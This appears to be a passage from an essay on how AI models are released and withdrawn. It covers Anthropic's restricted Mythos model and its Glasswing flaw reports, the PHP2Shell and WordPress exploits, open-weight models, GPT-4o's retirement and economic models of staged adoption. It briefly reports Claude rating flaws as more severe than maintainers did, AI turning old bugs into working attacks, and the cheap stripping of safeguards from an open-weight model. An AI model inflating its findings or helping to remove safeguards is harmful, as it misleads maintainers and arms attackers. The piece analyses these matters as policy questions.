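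Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of possible flaws its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November it listed 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, including many that nobody had reviewed, and knew that maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about one in eight.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has been checking these numbers against Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixed flaws in the ledger and called the result a staggering failure. The dashboard and the ledger also show different trends. The September figures come from his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

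| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 | 11,813 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 | 208 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | 202 | 217 | 15 |

Anthropic waits before publishing a flaw's details in the ledger, so the ledger may lag behind. Garrity suspects careless record-keeping. Even on the dashboard's more favourable count, Anthropic's models found 57 new possible flaws for every one patched.

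Many of the findings also seem less serious than Claude's ratings indicate. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Since October, Anthropic has offered maintainers a scanner whose findings they have to check themselves. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, went through 34 of the 45 reports he had received from Anthropic. Nineteen were not security flaws and six were minor. The 94% covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, so these results don't directly contradict it, but they suggest that unreviewed findings are much less reliable.

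VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity reads this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number exploited would also be low if the restrictions had worked, because they were meant to get flaws repaired before attackers learned of them. This number alone can't settle which explanation is right, because we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April.

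### Who should have had the model?

Willison supported the restriction on the day Anthropic announced it. He thought the caution was justified, though he noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to generate publicity. He called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off", even though he did not get access himself. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, had recently said that AI-written bug reports had gone from obvious rubbish to real findings within about a month.

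Saxe thinks the restrictions hurt the defenders they were supposed to protect. He believes defenders were already losing, and that the great promise of AI is that an organisation could have a hundred software agents for every human security engineer, all finding and fixing problems. Somebody has to turn a raw model into such a system, and he expects the ideas to come from a very wide group, including junior engineers, hobbyists and graduate students. He compares AI with earlier tools that both sides could use, such as Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made attacks. People feared those tools too, and he believes openness was the right choice each time. He says he would change his mind if the evidence changed.

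His history is useful, but Metasploit mostly packages known attacks, while Mythos Preview could devise new ones without an expert's help. Anthropic's figures also suggest that open-source projects had too few people to check and repair flaws. Giving the model to a million more people would have produced some more repairs, since some of them own code. It would also have sent many more reports to volunteers who were already asking for fewer.

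The security expert Bruce Schneier took a position between these two in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (Schneier on Security). He thought holding the model back was the kind of responsible behaviour that researchers had long urged. But Anthropic had published the model's successes without saying how often it raised false alarms, so outsiders could not judge the decision. The security company Aisle had also reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, public models. If that holds generally, the added risk of releasing Mythos was smaller than Anthropic suggested, and so was the benefit of giving it to the partners.

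Schneier also pointed out a gap in the choice of partners. Models do best on software that resembles what they trained on, such as browsers and popular open-source programs, and the first partners mostly make such software. Medical devices and industrial control systems get less protection, yet an attacker who knows such a system well could supply the knowledge that the model lacks. He therefore wanted access for academics and specialists in these fields, which is much narrower than public access. By June he had grown impatient. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic still withheld the details.

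The Stimson Center objects that when a company restricts a model, it decides whose systems get protection first, and nobody outside the company has a say. The export controls made this worse, because they showed other countries that Washington could cut off their access overnight. Stimson would put the money and attention into faster patching and stronger systems, and it criticised a proposed $700 million cut to the American government's cybersecurity agency. It conceded that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

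That concession narrows the dispute considerably. Willison, Schneier and Stimson can all accept a head start for defenders, and they disagree mainly about how long it should be, who should get it and who should decide. Only Saxe rejects it. A government can pay for faster repairs while a developer restricts a model, and a head start has little value without those repairs.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains one of them. PHP limits the memory each request to a website can use. If a request hit the limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run programs on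 the server without an account there.

Researchers had noticed bugs of this kind in 2024, but nobody could turn them into an attack, so the bugs weren't fixed. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that a team at the security firm Calif used AI to build working attacks. The Next Web reported that the audits had used models from OpenAI and Google. The maintainers spent months preparing a fix and quietly getting it to the largest web hosts. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that the maintainers' shortage of specialists and habit of deciding by consensus had delayed work on one of the flaws.

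On 20 October somebody posted about the flaws on a programmers' forum, and a screenshot of the attack tool leaked. The security company watchTowr publicly confirmed the flaws. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day to 21 October because of this, according to Daubois's *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026). The rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details that would have helped people protect themselves. Some organisations took their websites offline as a precaution, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026).

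At least one group of attackers did not need the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days earlier. The attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

Assessments of the damage changed over time. At the end of October, Whittaker wrote that the mass break-ins he had expected had not happened. He credited the months of quiet preparation and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. On 4 November, Ferreira (2026) described attacks that were ravaging servers in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. The threat-monitoring service OffSeq lists confirmed break-ins, including some to Palo Alto Networks security devices, and estimates that millions of servers are still vulnerable. A month later, security professionals were still arguing over whether they had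 overreacted, a question Irei (2026) discusses in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

This case supports both sides of the debate. AI helped defenders find an old flaw, mostly before attackers did. But AI also turned a bug that experts had dismissed for two years into a way to break into much of the web, and any attacker with a similar model might have done the same. The months of preparation protected the big hosts, but small site owners had no advance warning and had to install the patch just as attackers could start studying it.

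The discovery of a flaw in WordPress, the most popular software for building websites, is better evidence about public access. According to the security company Securonix, a researcher with an ordinary $200 subscription had a model search the code. In just over ten hours, and for roughly $25, the model found a serious flaw and a way to take over a site. The researcher doubted that any human could have done this in that time without AI. The case illustrates Saxe's argument, because no developer would have thought to put this researcher on a list of 50 partners.

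After WordPress released its patch, though, two other teams reproduced the whole attack within a weekend. People had used AI to compare the old code with the new, so working attack code was public before most site owners had installed the patch. Wide access had helped one person find the flaw, but it then left everyone else less time to deal with it. A defender has to install a patch on every machine, so easier discovery helps defenders only if they also install patches faster.

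### How long a head start lasts

A restriction on a hosted model buys time only until somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who defends open models, estimated the delay at six to 18 months in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written the week Mythos was announced. In June the Stimson Center cited a narrower estimate of his, six to nine months. Counting from April 2026, that would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January 2027. In early December the best open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones overall. The lag in hacking could be shorter or longer, and Lambert asked for it to be measured separately.

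According to Anthropic's dashboard, on 2 November maintainers had yet to patch about 4,460 of the flaws that the company had reported. At the pace of the preceding two months, patching them all would take more than three years. Many are presumably duplicates, false alarms or too minor to need a patch, and maintainers may speed up, but they would have to speed up a lot to clear the backlog soon.

Lambert doesn't think everyone could use an open Mythos. He guessed that running such a model would take about 100 specialised processors at around $10,000 a day, which rules out most hobbyists and petty criminals. A government or a well-funded criminal gang could still afford it, and the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling fast. He also thinks organisations could adapt an open model to check their own software, without waiting for a company to give them access. He admits that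 hacking might be the point at which releasing weights becomes morally doubtful, but he opposes a general ban, partly because another country would then build the best open models.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to make the model worse at hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and a month later the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

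Removing the material made the model fail about twice as many of the test's tasks. But its predecessor had scored 33%, and the model kept most of its improvement over that score. That may be because, as Lambert guessed in his essay, a model can learn most of what it needs for hacking by becoming extremely good at programming. Moonshot could not remove programming from the training data without ruining the product. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model further on the kind of material that Moonshot removed.

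## Can a release be taken back, and how much depends on that?

If Moonshot decided that publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro had been a mistake, it could delete its own copy of the weights, but the model would keep running on other people's computers. A developer that hosts its own models can withdraw a model or an update. OpenAI withdrew its flattering April 2025 update within about five days, and Anthropic took Fable offline three days after releasing it.

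Those two releases were only days old, though, and people had hardly begun to rely on them. A model that people have used for a year is harder to withdraw. Withdrawing a model also prevents only future harm. It doesn't return money to scam victims or make leaked information secret again.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which ChatGPT had offered since May 2024. Users got no transition period (Willison, 2025), and the older models disappeared from each account once it received GPT-5. Protests began within hours. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a Reddit post accusing OpenAI of a bait-and-switch received 10,000 upvotes. Its writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

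Altman promised the next day to bring the model back for subscribers. On 12 August he made it a default option for all paying users and said that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed the model again, VentureBeat reported.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on the social network X that carried the hashtag #keep4o during those days. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it, mostly for work. One user who ran a creative business called the model a partner and its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". The posts help to explain why people protested, but they came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how many of ChatGPT's users minded. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers roughly 57,000 posts. About a tenth of them dealt with users' rights and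 the governance of AI, including how far a company may change a model that people depend on.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o for another six months. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed time to move their work, that newer models now offered more of the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That share could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure probably understates how attached people were, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users.

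People protested again. A week before the retirement, the host of a live podcast told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in, according to Fortune (2026). This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could use the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and programmers could still reach it through the programming interface. Other companies' products could therefore continue to offer it.

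OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as a better product. Bringing the old model back was a commercial decision, not a failed safety recall, and OpenAI could have refused. If the old model had had a dangerous fault, the company would have had more reason to keep it withdrawn. But the case suggests that some faults are harder to remove than others. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. A developer can expect more protest when it removes a fault that people enjoy, such as flattery, than when it removes one that annoys them.

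Lai found that appeals to rights were more common in posts that described the change as forced on users, and concluded that companies should preserve users' choice when they replace a model. OpenAI did roughly that the second time, by offering the old and new models side by side for six months. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault can't do this, because the fault would keep harming people while the old model stayed available.

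### Weights that nobody can recall

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House's Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Its foreword compares these models with network equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, which another House committee had warned about in 2012. Small carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

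The report's foreword says that replacing an AI model can take months of work, but that finding all the copies is far harder than finding a radio on a tower. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarised the report as warning that removing Chinese models would take several years, but the foreword makes that point about earlier technology. Both time spans could be right, since one company might replace a model in months while a whole economy takes years to find every copy.

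The companies that the committees investigated give some idea of the work involved in replacing a model. DoorDash, the food delivery company, estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It had deployed Chinese models from 25 families. Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.

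Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which makes it much less likely that customers' data will reach China. But if Alibaba discovered a serious fault in Qwen, it couldn't install a fix on Airbnb's servers, and it might not know which other companies to warn. The same would be true of American open-weight models, which the chairmen want companies to use instead.

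Even if a company that learns of a fault has some reason to replace the model, an attacker has a reason to keep it. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The report came five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, a slightly shorter gap than Lambert had estimated. The committee adds that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Nobody can switch that model off the way Anthropic could switch off Fable.

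### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British commission on motor cars, which thought the cars' most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

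Developers can try to escape this dilemma by deploying early and widely, so that they discover the effects sooner. But the use that reveals a technology's effects also leads people to rely on it. A developer may learn in a month from a release to a hundred million people what it would learn in a year from a smaller one, but the larger release may also become hard to withdraw much sooner. Whether the developer gains depends on whether it learns the effects before that happens.

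In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that AI will probably have unintended effects that are difficult to reverse. He concludes that society should run more small experiments while it can still limit the damage, rather than pause development. Gans and other economists have also modeled this choice mathematically. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the damage.

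### If learning takes only time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagined an economy with many sectors, each of which starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In a disaster, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back. They suggest secondary schools as a possible example, where it may be impossible to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

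Nobody in the model knows whether a disaster is coming, and the only way to learn is to wait. Each year without one makes it slightly less likely that one will ever come. If μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then μ falls by λμ(1 − μ) a year while none occurs. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average, so λ is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%.

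A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain now exceeds its expected loss. The expected loss per year is μ × λ × η × L, where η is the chance that the sector can't switch back and L is everything it would then lose, including future output. So sectors where a disaster would do little damage should switch first, and the most dangerous ones last.

To see how slow this would be, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that the old technology improved by 2% a year, that half of the sectors could not switch back to it, and that the damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improved by 2.6% a year, the last sector should adopt it after about 40 years. If it improved by 3.8% a year, the last sector should wait almost 60.

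In this model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement also makes its misuse worse more quickly. And most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices little of them. When Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that the damage would be small compared with the benefits, faster improvement justified faster adoption.

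The 40 and 60 years aren't a forecast. By their formula, even the safest sector should wait about 18 years in the slower case and nine in the faster one. Much of this wait comes from their assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old, so switching gains nothing at first and even the slightest risk justifies waiting. A technology that was already much more useful than the one it replaced would justify an earlier start.

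They also found that private companies adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. This affects which companies adopt first. A use of AI that spreads disinformation might be very harmful to democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to adopt it.

### If only use reveals the damage

Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. They defended this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumed instead that people learn of the damage only by using the technology.

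His model has two periods. In each, AI brings a benefit b for every person who uses it. With probability p, AI is harmful, and each person's use also causes damage d. Somebody acting for society as a whole chooses what share of people adopt AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals that share, so discovery is certain if everyone adopts it.

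Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 5, and a gain in the second period counts for 0.9 times as much as the same gain today. This last number is the discount factor, δ. Whether everyone should adopt AI at once depends on what people can learn and whether they can stop:

- **No learning:** The expected gain in each period is 1 − 5p, which is positive if p is below 0.20.
- **Learning, and adoption is reversible:** The first period again brings 1 − 5p. If AI turns out to be safe, which has probability 1 − p, everyone keeps using it and gains another 1. If it turns out to be harmful, everyone stops and the second period brings nothing. The total is 1 − 5p + 0.9(1 − p), or 1.9 − 5.9p, which is positive if p is below 1.9/5.9, or about 0.32.
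- **Learning, and adoption is irreversible:** Consider the last person to adopt. Adopting now brings an expected 1 − 5p in the first period. By waiting to see what happened to everyone else, this person could avoid a net loss of 4 in the second period if AI proved harmful. So adopting now is better only if 1 − 5p is at least 0.9 × 4p. This means that p must be at most 1/8.6, or about 0.12.

The formulas for the three thresholds are b/d, (1 + δ)b/(d + δb) and b/((1 + δ)d − δb). The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator of the second, which would raise that threshold to 0.46. But the draft's own expression for the payoff, b − pd + δ(1 − p)b, gives a plus sign and a threshold of 0.32.

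If adoption is irreversible and p is somewhat above 0.12, the best choice is to let only some people adopt. Their experience may reveal the damage while the others can still stay out of it. Gans's payoffs give the following shares of people who should adopt in the first period:

| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning, reversible | Learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
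| 15% | Everyone | Everyone | 73% |
| 22% | Nobody | Everyone | 44% |
| 30% | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |
| 40% | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

At 22% or 30%, society should accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe, provided it can stop using AI afterwards. This is a precise version of OpenAI's argument. In the paper's 2025 published version, Gans again concludes that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and that the case is stronger if adoption may be reversible.

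The example cautiously assumes that a technology that proves safe brings benefits for only one more period. If the benefits continued forever, the reversible threshold would rise from 0.32 to 10/14, or about 0.71. It would then be worth trying some technologies that were more likely than not to be harmful, because the damage would last for only one period.

But no amount of learning justifies the trial if the damage is large enough. In each of the formulas, d appears only in the denominator, so all the thresholds fall towards zero as d grows without limit. With the benefit still at 1, everyone should adopt at once only if the probability of harm is below the following levels:

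| Damage | No learning | Learning, reversible | Learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 32% | 12% |
| 50 | 2% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.38% | 0.11% |

The acceptable probability of harm is about three or four times as high when adoption can be reversed, but falls to roughly a tenth when the damage is ten times as large. A developer's claim that it can always withdraw a hosted model is therefore a good reason to tolerate a somewhat higher chance of moderate harm, but not much chance of a catastrophe, which may do all its damage before anybody can switch the model off.

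### If a limited trial comes first

Gans's assumption about learning favours very wide releases, because it gives a trial with 1% of the public only a 1% chance of revealing the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allowed small trials to be much more informative. In their model, a trial with m users produces useful information with probability (m/k)^a, where k is the number of users that would make this certain. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 0, the more likely a small trial is to produce useful information.

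Suppose a developer needs a million users to be certain of learning something, and runs a trial with 10,000. The chance of learning it in the trial is 1/100 raised to the power a, which is 10% if a is 0.5 and 63% if a is 0.1. With 100,000 users, the chances rise to 32% and 79%. Distress among ChatGPT's users probably has a low a, since 10,000 users would have been enough to show it. A fault that appears only in a language few people speak has a higher a.

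Under Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer should release a system to everyone at once if the expected harm is smaller than the benefit. If the expected harm is larger, the developer should start with a trial and keep adding people until the information one more person is likely to provide no longer justifies the expected harm. When a is 0.5, doubling the net harm expected from each participant cuts the best trial size to a quarter, other things being equal.

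Without regulation, developers choose trials that are too large, or skip them, because they bear little of the harm to other people. Guerreiro and colleagues also assumed that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. The researchers therefore want a regulator to decide whether a system needs a trial and whether it may go on sale afterwards. They cite Project Glasswing as a real example of such a trial, although Anthropic said it aimed more to get software repaired than to learn about the model.

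Under this learning rule, a small trial does better than immediate adoption by everyone in Gans's example. Suppose the public consists of a million people and the probability of harm is 30%. If everyone adopts AI at once and can stop later, the expected gain is 1.9 − 5.9 × 0.3, or 0.13 per person. If 10,000 people try it first, with a 63% chance of revealing any harm, and everyone else adopts it in the second period if no harm is found, the expected gain across the whole public is 0.23 per person. This gain is higher even though 99% of people miss the benefits of the first period and the trial sometimes fails to detect the harm.

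Different assumptions can reverse this result. If the trial had only a 10% chance of revealing the harm, it would be nearly useless, because finding no harm would still leave the probability of harm at 28%, too high for a release. If the probability of harm were 10% from the start, releasing to everyone would gain 1.31 per person, compared with 0.68 for starting with the more informative trial. So a wide first release is best when the system is probably safe, or when only a very large group can reveal the harm.

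In this comparison, releasing the technology to everybody at a 30% probability of harm makes sense only if society can undo the release. The informative trial makes sense even if it can't be undone, because at worst 10,000 people are left with a harmful technology and everyone else can still refuse it.

### What the models leave out

Gans assumed that full use is certain to reveal any damage by the second period. That is reasonable for insults from a chatbot, but not for flattery or hidden errors in code. If full use revealed the damage only one time in ten, the reversible threshold in his example would fall from 0.32 to 0.21, barely above the 0.20 that applies with no learning. Almost all the advantage of a wide release would be gone, because the developer could still withdraw the system at any time but usually wouldn't know there was a reason to.

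In all three models, the reversibility of adoption is set in advance and doesn't depend on the number of users. Acemoglu and Lensman gave each sector a set chance of not being able to switch back. Gans treated adoption as either fully reversible or fully irreversible. Guerreiro and colleagues assumed that a developer can withdraw its system after a trial. If it can't, the only choices in their model are to release the system to everyone or ban it. Setting reversibility in advance leaves out one of the best reasons for a trial, which is that a developer can end an agreement with 10,000 testers far more easily than it can take a model away from hundreds of millions of people who have arranged their work or free time around it. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights, which is irreversible, can also run the trial on a hosted version first and then decide whether to publish.

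In the models, the damage also stops as soon as somebody discovers it, if adoption is reversible. In practice, a company first has to accept the evidence, agree that the fault is serious and give up the income. Acemoglu and Lensman, like Guerreiro and colleagues, allow for companies that ignore harm to others when they decide to release a system. But a company may be more reluctant to withdraw a system than to hold one back, because by then it has customers who will complain.

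Finally, in the models, a technology harms its users or society at a steady rate. They don't include attackers who study a release and get better at exploiting it, as happened with the jailbreaks of 2023. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption could increase the risks as well as speed up learning, and they suggest that in that case it might be worthwhile to try a technology in a few sectors first. Gans similarly calls for small experiments, although his model gives the strongest support to a wide release.

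## Does early release prepare society, or does it speed up the race?

A release affects people who never use the product. Schools, hospitals and governments find out what AI can do and can start to prepare for it. Rival developers find out too, and see how many customers want the product, so they may build faster and test less. OpenAI emphasises the preparation, while its critics emphasise the race. Both effects can be real, and early release then helps on balance only if society gains more time from the early warning than it loses to the race.

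### Why people might need to meet AI early

The argument that early release prepares society assumes that people adapt only to things they have encountered. Suppose a developer improves its models in secret for five years and then releases the last one. Teachers, judges and bank managers would have to cope with five years of progress at once. If the developer released a model every year, these people could deal with each step separately, and they would make their first mistakes with a weak system. OpenAI has argued since 2023 that this makes a gradual transition safer.

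The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, looks to history for support. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* describes how fire, the printing press, electricity and the internet each brought rapid innovation and real risks while institutions raced to catch up. Fire burned down cities before people learned to build with materials that resist it. These examples suggest that societies eventually adapt, but they don't show whether a slower spread would have meant fewer losses along the way.

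*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. If scammers imitate a relative's voice, for example, phone companies could make caller numbers harder to fake, banks could delay large transfers to new accounts, and insurers could compensate victims. Bernardi and colleagues think society will need such measures more as the number of developers grows, because it gets harder to control which systems people build and who can use them.

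The bank can take all of these measures without its customers using a chatbot. It needs to know that voice imitation works and that criminals will soon have it, which a demonstration could show. A mass release is much better at getting the bank's attention, though. It also reveals changes that nobody would think to demonstrate, such as how pupils do their homework.

### What four years of mass use have changed

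ChatGPT got politicians' attention. Within a year of its launch in November 2022, the White House had called in the heads of the leading AI companies, Altman had testified before the US Senate, and the British government had hosted the first international summit on AI safety. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) noted that by April 2025 Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea and several other countries had public institutes working on AI safety. GPT-3 had been available to programmers since 2020 and had prompted no comparable response. The difference was probably the number of users, since politicians can easily ignore a tool that only programmers have tried.

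Early release can draw attention to AI without preparing institutions for it. New York City blocked ChatGPT on its schools' networks in January 2023 and lifted the block that May. In September 2026 it banned pupils in elementary and middle schools from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all pupils, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). These restrictions may be a form of adaptation, if the schools imposed them after seeing what the technology did. But almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, the country's two largest school districts were still deciding whether pupils should use generative AI at all, and the models had improved greatly by then.

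An AP-NORC poll found in October 2026 that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. The poll doesn't measure how well prepared they are, and without any releases many of them might have had no opinion. Still, if regular releases were supposed to let people feel they were keeping up, they don't seem to have worked for most people.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They see great benefits in AI and expect capable models to stay widely available, so they aren't arguing for keeping AI from the public. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. If they are right, a new release gives a court or a hospital something to adapt to without making it adapt faster. And if resilience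 is still so neglected after four years of mass use, releases evidently don't produce much of it by themselves, so somebody has to organise it and pay for it.

Organisations might protect people by adopting AI slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) argues that where mistakes can cost lives, use lags decades behind invention. That already looks doubtful for some essential systems. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of America's critical infrastructure, and that its adoption is outpacing people's ability to guard against the risks.

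### Does access give people power?

In OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) argued in June that societies are fragile when power is concentrated and resilient when it is widely shared. This argument doesn't depend on how quickly institutions learn. They therefore want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They compare AI with electricity, which they say mattered most because of the uses people found for it, and with cars, which they say became broadly beneficial only because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences, crash tests and roads. The goal, they write, was never to stop people from driving.

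The history of the car is less encouraging than some supporters of early release suggest. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but the US government did not require seatbelts in new cars until 1968. By then well over a million Americans had died on the roads. Drivers also need a licence, which is a form of vetting that OpenAI does not require of ChatGPT users.

A more basic problem with the argument is that access to a hosted model isn't control over it. OpenAI decides what ChatGPT refuses to do, how much it costs and when it changes, as users of GPT-4o found out. The comparison with electricity fails here, because a power company can't see what its customers write by electric light or cut the power when it disapproves. And if a billion people depend on a handful of companies, those companies gain income, data and political influence, so wide use of hosted models can concentrate power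 even as it helps each user.

Somebody who can check a contract or a medical bill with a chatbot is better placed to deal with a landlord or a hospital, and can switch to a competitor if the chatbot gets worse. But this doesn't give them a say in what AI companies build. Open weights give more control to people who can afford to run the models, but also let them remove the safeguards.

Altman and Pachocki also set OpenAI the goal of building an automated AI researcher. They expect that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of the company's research. Giving every person on Earth an assistant wouldn't spread that kind of power, because the systems designing the next generation of AI would be working inside OpenAI. But they accept that the world might need to slow frontier development so that resilience and safety can keep up, and they want an international organisation that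 could coordinate this.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time society has to prepare for a dangerous ability. This period starts when the ability first appears in the most advanced models and ends when it spreads to models that almost anyone can use.

The buffer exists because building the best model in the world gets more expensive each year, while reproducing any particular ability gets cheaper. An ability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. A government that wanted to keep that ability from terrorists forever would have to monitor more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were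 enough and everyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

She concludes that society should use the delay to prepare instead of trying to make it permanent. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, invest in vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies rework their security. She proposes lengthening the delay by holding back the spread of an ability for a limited time and by recognising earlier that the ability is coming, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps novices to make a biological weapon. Earlier recognition doesn't require a public release, so society can start preparing while the model is still in the laboratory.

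The buffer also makes it possible to compare the two effects of an early release. Preparation time is the time between defenders learning about an ability and that ability becoming widely available. An early release makes both happen sooner. In this invented example, a developer finishes a model with a new hacking ability in month 0. If the developer releases the model, its safeguards block that ability until somebody publishes an open-weight equivalent.

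| What the developer does | Defenders learn of the ability | Open-weight equivalent appears | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing for a year, then releases | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Releases at once, and rivals keep their pace | Month 0 | Month 24 | 24 months |
| Releases at once, and rivals speed up a little | Month 0 | Month 15 | 15 months |
| Releases at once, and rivals speed up a lot | Month 0 | Month 8 | 8 months |
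| Publishes its test results but not the model | Month 0 | Month 20 | 20 months |

Releasing at once warns defenders 12 months earlier, so it gains them time unless it also makes the ability spread more than 12 months sooner. Publishing the test results does nearly as well as the best case here, but I have assumed that defenders take the results seriously and that rivals react only mildly. Rivals may react more strongly than that, because an announcement may excite them almost as much as a product does. If the safeguards on the released model fail, defenders' time to prepare ends that day.

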